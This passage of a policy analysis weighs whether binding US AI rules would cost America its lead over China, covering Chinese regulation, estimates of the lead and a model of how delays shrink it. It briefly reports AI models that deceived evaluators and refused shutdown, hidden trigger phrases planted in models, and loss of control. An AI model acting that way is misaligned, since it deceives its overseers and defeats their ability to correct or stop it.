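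Wagener calls his estimate conservative because he used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic effect, but a low forecast doesn't make it cautious to attribute the whole effect to one law. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. The contracting part was larger then, at $65 billion, because Wagener assumed that AI made workers 25 percent more productive. The total has since more than doubled, mainly because he switched to a different forecast of AI's benefits.

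The estimate counts government savings from the use of AI across the economy and leaves out Chinese developers, so even a sound version would not measure competition with China. Wagener says that preemption would also help the United States "beat China in the AI race", but does not quantify that benefit. A state law on hiring software could cost the Treasury money without delaying the training of any frontier model. A federal licence that delayed the best American model by six months could reduce the American lead but barely affect tax receipts through 2035.

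### Since SB 53 and the EU duties took effect

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Frontier development continued, and five months after SB 53 took effect, models such as Anthropic's Mythos were powerful enough to prompt President Trump's order on voluntary testing. OpenAI's support for further Californian bills in September 2026 also suggests that it did not think the existing duties had seriously slowed it, though it had a reputation to repair after its security incidents.

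Such evidence can rule out a very large effect, but not a small one. Suppose a developer releases a major model about every four months and new reporting duties delay each release by a week. The delay is about 6 percent of the interval, and ordinary variation in how long training and testing take would hide it. Rising investment, better chips and AI tools that help write code may also speed up development while a rule slows it. To find the rule's effect, a researcher would need to know how fast the same companies would have moved without it.

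An unchanged pace would be even weaker evidence about the effects of stricter rules. SB 53 doesn't make developers wait, so they could carry on as before under it and still lose months under a licensing law, or cancel products under a broad liability law. In Europe, enforcement for new models began only in August 2026, so there has been very little time to see how companies behave when they can be fined.

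Withheld products are more visible evidence, but they are easy to misread. When opponents of SB 1047 cited Apple and Meta for keeping AI products out of the EU, the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models were still a year away, so they could have influenced those decisions only if the companies were anticipating them. An American rule might have a larger effect, because few developers could give up their home market.

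A developer's own records would be the best evidence of delay. They could show when a model was technically ready, when the company released it, and how much of the time between was spent on tests it would have run anyway. With such records from before and after a disclosure law and a liability law, researchers could compare the two laws directly. But only a few companies build frontier models, nearly all of them sell in California, and each new model differs from the last, so even with full access researchers would have very few cases to compare.

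## How China regulates AI, and whether its developers are less constrained

The second premise of the China argument is that Chinese developers would be slowed less than American ones. David Sacks relied on this premise in January 2025 to attack President Biden's executive order. By then, China had been regulating AI for about three years. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations and calls them the most burdensome in the world. But most of them concern what AI systems show or tell the public, so they can burden a developer heavily while leaving its research on new models largely unregulated.

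### Five sets of rules, 2022 to 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the early regulation of AI. Its first AI rules took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which news, videos or goods a person sees in an app. Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that platforms added ways to turn off personalised recommendations. The rules also required companies to spread "positive energy", which was too vague to enforce, and created a register of algorithms that later regulations reused.

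Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, requiring labels on synthetic media and checks on users' real names. The measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have had the largest effect on companies that build large models. In March 2025 regulators adopted wider labelling rules, which took effect that September. The rules require providers to mark AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's metadata.

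China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They affect products such as AI companions, which *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes as chatbots built for personalised, emotionally intense conversation. Officials worry that chatbots will make people psychologically dependent or endanger children, according to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026). The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents as the rules approached. Chinese rules can evidently take a product off the market, but removing a companion app does not slow the training of a frontier model.

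### Getting a chatbot approved

A Chinese company that builds a chatbot for the general public must first screen the training data for prohibited material. It must then ask the model thousands of questions on "sensitive" subjects, which range from inciting subversion of the state to age discrimination. The model has to give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch.

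In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) calls this a licensing requirement and writes that no other country had one for such services. It is similar in form to the licensing Sam Altman proposed in 2023, but Altman wanted models tested for dangerous abilities, while the Chinese questions mostly test what a model will say.

Approval was slow at first. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for a decision, and that others saw the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial applications. Zhang thought the licence had not significantly impeded the major companies. She noted that the CAC approved 11 of them, including Baidu and SenseTime, on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the measures took effect.

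The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Baidu released an invitation-only version of its chatbot in March 2023 and could not open it to everyone for more than five months, although the company may have needed some of that time anyway. The process then became quicker. More than 40 models and related applications had approval by January 2024, and lawyers told Zhang that many companies now only had to file their assessments with a local CAC office. Singer and Sheehan count 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

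### Sheehan's case: heavy rules and rapid progress

The gap between the best Chinese and American models narrowed after the generative AI measures took effect, though Sheehan recalls that it had seemed likely to widen. He credits the narrowing mainly to resources such as computing power, but he also thinks China's regulatory approach helped the country keep innovating. Officials call this approach "small, fast, flexible". They issued narrow rules quickly and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write. Regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, but years of meetings with developers about test procedures and results made their enforcement more reasonable.

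Sheehan writes that regulation did not cause China to catch up, and that Washington should not simply imitate Beijing. Nobody knows whether Chinese companies would have caught up sooner without the rules. The delays he describes support premise 1, since the licensing requirement delayed products for months and drove some companies out of the field.

Waiting for approval also hurt companies less in China than it might in America. Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, so a company awaiting approval was unlikely to lose its customers to OpenAI. An American company waiting for a licence could lose customers to a Chinese model that anyone can download.

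China's rules are also hard to use as an answer to premise 2 because they have applied for years, so Chinese companies' current pace already reflects any delay they cause. A new American rule would add a delay only on the American side, unless Beijing responded with a new rule of its own. Sheehan's evidence shows that Sacks was wrong to suggest China left its developers alone. It is more useful against premise 3, because it shows that a country can impose a substantial burden on its AI companies without losing ground.

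### Zhang's case: strict on speech, lenient on industry

Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued that China's government kept tight control of information but treated the AI industry generously, and that its laws served partly to reassure investors. She thought people who looked only at the length of China's rulebook misunderstood it. This "strategic lenient" approach, she argued, could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

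Her main evidence is the softening of the generative AI measures between the draft of April 2023 and the final text of July. The draft required both training data and model output to be accurate, a standard Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. The final text required only appropriate measures and due diligence, a change similar to California's move from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in SB 1047. The CAC also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content. The draft required providers to suspend or end service to users who broke the rules, but the final text let them issue a warning or limit some functions instead.

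The most important change for frontier development limited the final measures to services offered to the public in China. A laboratory can train and study a model, or use it in-house to help build the next one, without passing the question tests.

Abiri counts only two substantive concessions in the same revision, the removal of the requirement that every service be licensed and the removal of the accuracy clause. He also cautions that outsiders must infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive drafts, because officials deliberate in private.

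Zhang supports her case with events after the measures took effect. When she wrote in early 2024, the authorities had not used any of the recent AI laws to hold a Chinese company accountable for an AI-related infringement. A Beijing court had also recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture, and the presiding judge said that this would encourage people to use the technology. The state had its own reasons to be lenient, because it invested in AI companies, supplied them and bought from them. CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* also describes enforcement as lax, but adds that the government steps in when a company or product challenges the Communist Party's control. Zhang did not recommend the approach, and warned in a newspaper article that shielding large companies from accountability could eventually stifle innovation (Zhang, 2023).

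The leniency she describes may not last. From 2020 to 2022, a government crackdown on technology companies cut their market value by more than $1 trillion. Singer and Sheehan see a recurring pattern in which Beijing loosens its rules when it feels technologically behind and tightens them when it feels strong. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial officials reportedly began to screen its potential investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports. These measures are not in the AI regulations, but they could make it harder for a developer to raise money or work with foreign researchers. If the pattern holds, premise 2 will be weakest when Chinese companies are closest to the American frontier.

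### Binding and voluntary duties on catastrophic risk

Sheehan and Zhang disagree partly because "regulation" covers very different things. The table separates rules about content and harm to users from rules about catastrophic risk, and services offered to the public from research that stays inside a company.

| Risk | Public service in China | Internal research |
|---|---|---|
| Political content and harm to users | Binding duties, including registration, data screening, question tests and labels | Outside the 2023 measures |
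| Catastrophic risk | Voluntary commitments, guidance and a policy on AI agents, with a mandatory standard in draft | Mainly voluntary commitments and guidance |

Sheehan's case is based on the public services in the first row. Premise 2 is much more plausible for catastrophic risk, the main concern of the American frontier bills, although China has paid more attention to that risk in recent years. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained linked to geopolitical competition. Around the time of R1's release in January 2025, sixteen companies announced safety commitments similar to those developers from around the world had made in Seoul the year before.

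In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a danger and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The penalty for falling short is unclear. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said would be the first of its kind in the world.

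The broadest document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, a national standards committee, published under the CAC's guidance on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of its progress will exceed human control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, points out that the framework discusses models that deceived their evaluators and refused to shut down.

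But the framework is guidance, not law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview republished by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, that regulators can still use it as a standard when they supervise companies. Singer and Sheehan thought Chinese developers might also have become more reluctant to depart from the party's unwritten expectations. A company might therefore follow the framework as carefully as it would a law. Even so, by late 2026 China had no clear equivalent to SB 53's penalties for breaking a published safety framework.

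The State Council, China's cabinet, included a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plan for 2023, and a group of scholars published a model text. The government then postponed the law and kept adding to its existing rules. In April 2026, Zhang Linghan's *Progressive AI regulation* still described China's approach as a series of rapid, targeted responses rather than a single overarching law.

### The mirror argument in Beijing

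Chinese officials and companies could make the argument in reverse, that rules in China would help the United States, and something close to this appeared in 2023. Chinese leaders had seen from ChatGPT that their companies were behind, and Singer and Sheehan write that the leaders became willing to give up some control to close the gap. Scholars held meetings to criticise the draft measures on generative AI, and Baidu quietly lobbied for changes. Zhang Linghan welcomed the final version in an article whose title said that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity.

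That slogan resembles premise 4, that falling behind is worse than the harm a rule would prevent, but it does not mention the United States, and Baidu made its case in private. Officials also had strong domestic reasons to relax the rules. The economy had grown only 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment passed 21 percent in June 2023. Abiri finds a "comparable, though not identical" willingness in Beijing to give up rules for speed. He quotes President Xi Jinping calling AI a strategic technology in April 2025, but Xi also warned of its unprecedented risks in the same speech.

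In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower frontier development, and for tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the American lead. China's foreign ministry described his essay as "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing saw such appeals as an attempt to lock in the American advantage, according to Enikos' *Κίνα*, a Greek report of the article. In another Global Times piece, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) cited Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, who had said that America would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. Chinese experts quoted in the piece saw his position and Amodei's as two ways of containing China.

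These were objections to an American proposal, not to China's own rules. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan 2026) found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei talked about China and hardly discussed slowing down. Many Chinese experts doubted his motives or thought the plan unworkable, but some influential ones were privately interested in pacing development.

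Chinese officials also defended regulation that week. A foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing put equal emphasis on development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Framework 3.0 takes a similar position but calls innovation the first priority. OhmyNews points out that the framework lists supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI. Competition with the United States therefore influences how China defines safety, but there is little public evidence that Chinese officials or companies cite it against particular Chinese rules as often as Americans cite competition with China against American ones.

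### Licensing without many lawsuits

China has regulated AI and still made rapid progress, which refutes the strongest version of the American argument, that a country cannot do both. Its rules include a form of licensing, which would be expected to slow developers more than other kinds of rule. But the Chinese licence covers the launch of a public service and uses a test with a known pass mark. An American agency judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would have no such settled list of questions, and might take much longer.

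China offers even less evidence about the effects of liability. Zhang contrasts its lenient courts and regulators with the United States, where AI companies face private lawsuits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination. The copyright cases had already pushed some developers to negotiate payments to publishers for training data. Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones without comparable pressure at home, so their success cannot show whether liability on the scale of SB 1047 would have slowed American companies. Zhang expects Chinese companies' legal advantage to shrink as they expand abroad, where foreign customers could sue them too.

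## How large the American lead is, and how much of it a rule could cost

The third premise of the China argument is that a binding rule would delay American developers long enough for them to lose their lead. That depends on how long the lead is, and researchers disagree. In 2026, most estimates in months fell between four and nine, although the best Chinese models looked almost level with the best American ones in some comparisons of scores on standard tests (benchmarks).

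### The main measures

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports the latest results of Stanford University's annual AI Index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (CAISI, 2026), and a newer Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

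Two reports give figures from the autumn. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* covers a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a newer Epoch AI comparison.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index, April 2026 | Scores of the best American and Chinese models | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, in five fields | About 8 months |
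| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, longer series | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
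| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Scores on the LiveBench benchmark | 3 percent |
| Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these gaps had narrowed. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in 2026. Stanford's figure fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in the thirteen months before the 2025 edition, according to Abiri, but rose slightly to 2.7 percent in 2026.

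Other estimates cover much the same range. David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at three to twelve months, according to a Chinese translation of its report posted on the website Huxiu.

### Why the numbers differ

A small percentage gap in scores can represent many months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152, a difference of about 5 percent between models released ten days apart in December 2025. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7.4-point gap amounts to more than six months of progress. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent figure is therefore consistent with a lead of several months.

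The percentage gap also depends heavily on the index used. In late November, about two months after DeepSeek released the model behind the 3 percent figure, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28 percent. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse, and Anthropic had released a stronger model.

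The choice of tests also explains why DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about V4 Pro. DeepSeek's results put it level with American models about two months older, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. This puts models on one scale, so CAISI can look for the date when American models reached the same ability.

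V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, it scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which counters the suspicion that it picked ones that favored American models. But outsiders cannot check a private test, and CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

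Private tests are useful because developers train towards the public ones. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, says many laboratories, not only Chinese ones, commonly buy training data for benchmarks on which they are behind. It says the GLM-5.3 model probably has a narrower range of abilities than the leading American models.

Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In cyberattack tests that the British and American institutes ran that month, however, it fell well behind the best American models. Given 41 software flaws to exploit, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company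 network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warns that these results come from only a few tests. But AISI also found a wider gap for other open models on long attacks than on short tasks, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*.

The measured lead also depends on timing, because companies release models in jumps. By September, new American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth place. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, lists three ways to turn such jumps into months: counting from the American model just below the Chinese one, counting from the American model just above it, or fitting a smooth trend through all of them. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 scored a little above GPT-5, released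 more than eight months earlier, and a little below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Either number is a defensible estimate of the lag. Epoch's four-month figure for open models is similarly ambiguous, because the average gap was also eight index points, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate.

That four-month figure compares open models with closed ones. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so it is a reasonable estimate of the Chinese lag, but it leaves out closed Chinese models.

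Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A comparison of only released models that week would have understated the American lead.

### DeepSeek's shock in early 2025

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 probably did more than any measurement to persuade Americans that the lead was short. Sheehan recalls that V3 shook Silicon Valley's confidence and took hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology shares. R1, which followed in January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, which had come out four months and one month earlier. Later that year CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, security, adoption and cost, even though low cost had been R1's main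 attraction.

Opponents of regulation took R1 as evidence for premise 3, as OpenAI did when it asked for relief from state laws in March 2025. Abiri and Sheehan used the same evidence of China's rapid catch-up to defend regulation. OpenAI and Abiri disagree about what a short lead is worth, and R1 cannot settle that question.

R1 is a poor argument against frontier rules in particular. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train it, one twenty-fifth of the threshold in California's SB 53. An American company using DeepSeek's methods could have built an equally good model without taking on any of the law's frontier duties. The law's supporters also have some reason to worry, because the threshold would have missed a model close to the frontier.

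### What else determines the lead

Sheehan, who ranks capital, researchers and computing power above policy, writes that China trains more top AI researchers than any other country. The American lead therefore probably comes mostly from money and chips. The AI Index reported $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Mario Draghi expected a single leading model to soon cost about ten times that. Z.ai has since been able to raise money more easily, because its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July. But Bloomberg Intelligence expects that the Chinese AI industry may stay unprofitable until 2030, partly because of a price war.

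Export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese substitutes are slower. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT is rated at 2 petaflops (2 quadrillion operations a second) in a low-precision format, while Nvidia's Rubin is rated at 50 petaflops for running models. In late 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases. A Tom's Hardware journalist projected that these curbs and better defences against copying could widen the gap from 3–6 months to as much as 9. If this projection is even roughly right, a change in chip policy can shift the lead by several months.

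Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence is more doubtful about export controls, because Chinese researchers have learned to get more out of their hardware. Epoch's estimates partly support him. Moonshot used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking. xAI may have used more than a hundred times as many for Grok 4, which came out four months earlier and scored only 2.4 points higher. Part of the reason may be that followers can use methods the leaders have already worked out.

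Chinese developers may also copy the leaders' models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on hacking, since a copied model could do well on common tasks without acquiring the harder skills. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves.

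There is even less evidence about energy and theft. Electricity limits how many chips a company can run, but OpenAI's claim that China has an advantage in energy doesn't show how much of the lead depends on energy. Theft of a leading model's weights could wipe out most of the lead in released models, and more suddenly than any of these other influences, though the thief would still need chips to run the model and skilled people to build its successor.

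The Trump administration's decision to allow H200 sales to China remains the best-documented case of loosening chip controls while citing the American lead as a reason to oppose AI rules. Anthropic, by contrast, called for stricter export controls in May 2026 and, in the same week, supported Illinois's transparency and audit bill, SB 315, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

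### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that the American lead is *L* months, that a rule delays every release by *d* months, and that it also slows research by a fraction *s*. After *t* months, the lead in released models is

*L* − *d* − *s* × *t*

provided that Chinese developers keep to the old American pace. This assumption is reasonable, because Epoch's average lag of seven months since 2023 suggests that the two countries have been advancing at similar speeds.

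A rule that delays each release by 30 days shortens an eight-month lead to about seven months. Later releases don't shorten it further, because each is also 30 days late and the interval between models doesn't change. A rule that slows progress by 5 percent shortens the lead by 1.2 months (0.05 × 24) over two years, and by another 0.6 months in each year after that.

The result is much worse for the developer if it cannot start on its next model until it has permission to release the current one. If a model normally takes four months to develop and the 30-day wait makes that five, the developer makes only as much progress in two years as it would have made in 19.2 months without the wait.

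| Effect of the rule | Loss after two years | Left of an eight-month lead | Left of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release comes 30 days later, but research continues | 1 month | 7 months | 3 months |
| Progress is 5 percent slower | 1.2 months | 6.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Each four-month development cycle takes 30 days longer | 4.8 months | 3.2 months | None: 0.8 months behind |

In the table's first row, the one-month loss affects only released models, and the American lead in research doesn't shrink. If Chinese developers rely on distilling released American models, the wait before release delays them too, and the lead in products shrinks by less than a month. A one-month loss would also be hard to detect, since it is smaller than the differences between the measures of the gap.

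### Which rules could cost the lead

Disclosure duties like those in SB 53 could not plausibly eliminate the American lead. If writing the reports delayed each release by a week, the lead would shrink by about a quarter of a month. To eliminate even a four-month lead within two years, a rule would have to slow American progress by a sixth, and it is hard to see how publishing documents could do that. OpenAI evidently didn't expect SB 315 to have that effect, because it endorsed the bill alongside Anthropic in May 2026, two weeks after CAISI estimated the American lead over DeepSeek at eight months. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who had warned Governor Newsom about China the year before, now hoped that similar laws in several large states would amount to a national standard.

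The longer pre-release testing lasts, the more of the American lead it could use up. For a developer that joined the programme and would otherwise have released its models at once, the 90 days in President Trump's cancelled order would have left five months of an eight-month lead but only one month of a four-month lead. The 30 days in the signed version would have left three months even of the shorter lead. Trump's worry about the lead was therefore a reasonable objection to a long wait if he believed the lower estimates, but it is a weak objection to a short one.

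Licensing could erase the whole lead if the agency were slow. A review as long as the Food and Drug Administration's 9.9 months would exceed either lead in released models. Requiring a licence to begin training would do more damage than requiring one to release, because the company would lose research time with every new model. If the agency had a strict 30-day limit and let research continue during the review, licensing would reduce the lead no more than the testing programme would, unless the agency refused the licence.

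The effect of liability is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how developers respond to the risk of a lawsuit. Liability would have to slow research by a third to eliminate an eight-month lead in two years. Most of the responses that SB 1047's opponents predicted would slow it far less, because a developer that cancels a risky product can continue the underlying research. Liability could slow research more if it led companies to abandon large training runs, as Chamber of Progress predicted, but the association did not estimate how many.

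A pause on advanced development, like the one Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want, would shorten the American lead by about a month for every month it lasted, unless China also paused. Premise 3 applies more clearly to a pause than to any of the other proposals.

Security duties could instead help preserve the lead. Suppose that the theft of the best American model would eliminate an eight-month lead. A rule that reduced the chance of such a theft by 12.5 percentage points would then save one month of the lead on average, as much as a 30-day release delay would take away.

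## Whether keeping the lead justifies forgoing rules

The fourth premise of the China argument is that losing the lead would be worse than the harm that binding rules would prevent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to saying this in June 2026, when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Whether he was right depends on what the United States would use the lead for, and some of those uses require rules.

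### Military power, security and influence

The most ambitious claim is that the lead could bring lasting military superiority. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the "dominance doctrine" and reconstruct it from its supporters' writings. In their reconstruction, AI systems first take over most AI research. Whoever reaches that point first then improves faster than everyone else, so a small gap grows. The leader uses its better AI to develop drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and can eventually disarm any rival with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

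If that is right, even a small increase in the chance of losing the lead could outweigh most ordinary harms. The claim would also answer Abiri's objection that a short lead isn't worth much. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against an AI far more intelligent than people. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly.

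The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect the same fast progress and powerful systems but think people will lose control of them. The forecast that makes the lead most valuable also makes an accident most dangerous, so anyone who uses it to defend premise 4 needs a separate reason to believe that developers can keep control without rules.

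A more modest security benefit doesn't depend on such forecasts. In November 2026 Bessent said that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That spring, Anthropic's Mythos had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix theirs (AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*). If a Chinese model can find such flaws months later, the banks will have had those months to prepare. This is a good reason to want even a short lead, but it is also a reason to test a model like Mythos and limit access to it while others repair their systems.

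The lead might also bring influence over the technology that other countries use. Christina Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute who now works for the company Scale AI, makes this case in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025). She worries about censorship in Chinese models and about a law that gives the Chinese state access to company data it considers relevant to national security. Chinese engineers might also learn to hide instructions in a model that make it misbehave when a user types a particular phrase. Knight compares the danger to that posed by Huawei, the telecoms company whose equipment runs in more than 70 percent of 4G networks in sub-Saharan Africa.

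These concerns are serious, but a lead in capability doesn't determine which models people use. DeepSeek's assistant was the most popular app in Apple's store in the United States and 51 other countries in January 2025, although the best American models were still ahead. Knight attributes the appeal of DeepSeek's R1 model partly to its being free to download. She recommends more open American models and more work with allies on international standards, though she warns that heavy regulation stifles innovation. In May 2026 Bessent likewise wanted to build "US best practices, US values" into the technology and take them to the rest of the world. A country without its own testing standards has little to offer in such an effort.

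### Negotiating from ahead

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent announced that the United States and China would begin talks on how to keep powerful AI models away from criminals and terrorists. In his best-known argument for keeping the lead, he said the United States could have such talks "because we are in the lead" and doubted that they would happen if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

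Aschenbrenner had given a fuller version of the argument in 2024. He argued that once it was clear the United States would win the AI race, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for common safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. American developers with a healthy lead could also give up part of it to spend extra time on safety.

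This may be the strongest reason to value the lead, but it does little to justify rejecting rules, because the plan is to use up the lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt the plan would work. It assumes China would wait for the United States to gain a decisive advantage instead of attacking first, and that an American government with such power would care enough about safety and would not use the power against its own people. China might also refuse a deal that made its inferior position permanent. Chinese critics of Dario Amodei's proposals have already accused the United States of wanting to keep China in that position permanently.

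### How speed can reduce security

Abiri accepts national security as the goal and argues that weaker rules would undermine it. In the near term, he expects more cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, frontier models could guide small groups through designing and producing biological weapons, which once required a state laboratory. In the long term, developers racing each other might deploy systems they cannot control. A foreign government or terrorist group that obtains an unsafe American model can use it against the United States.

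American rules can't prevent all of this, since a terrorist could use an unregulated Chinese model instead. But this matters less when the American lead is long. If Chinese developers are eight months behind, an American safeguard can keep a dangerous new ability from becoming available for about eight months, unless someone steals the model. A longer lead therefore makes a safety rule more useful, and makes the delay caused by the rule less likely to let Chinese developers catch up.

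Rendall and colleagues give further reasons why a race could make the United States less safe. It would leave less time and money for research on controlling AI, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. A government that feared falling permanently behind might attack its rival's data centres, though nuclear weapons are a strong deterrent. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would become more dangerous. They also cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI to avoid losing to a rival.

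### The race model

"Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in *AI & Society*, describes this temptation mathematically. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so adding safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

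Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

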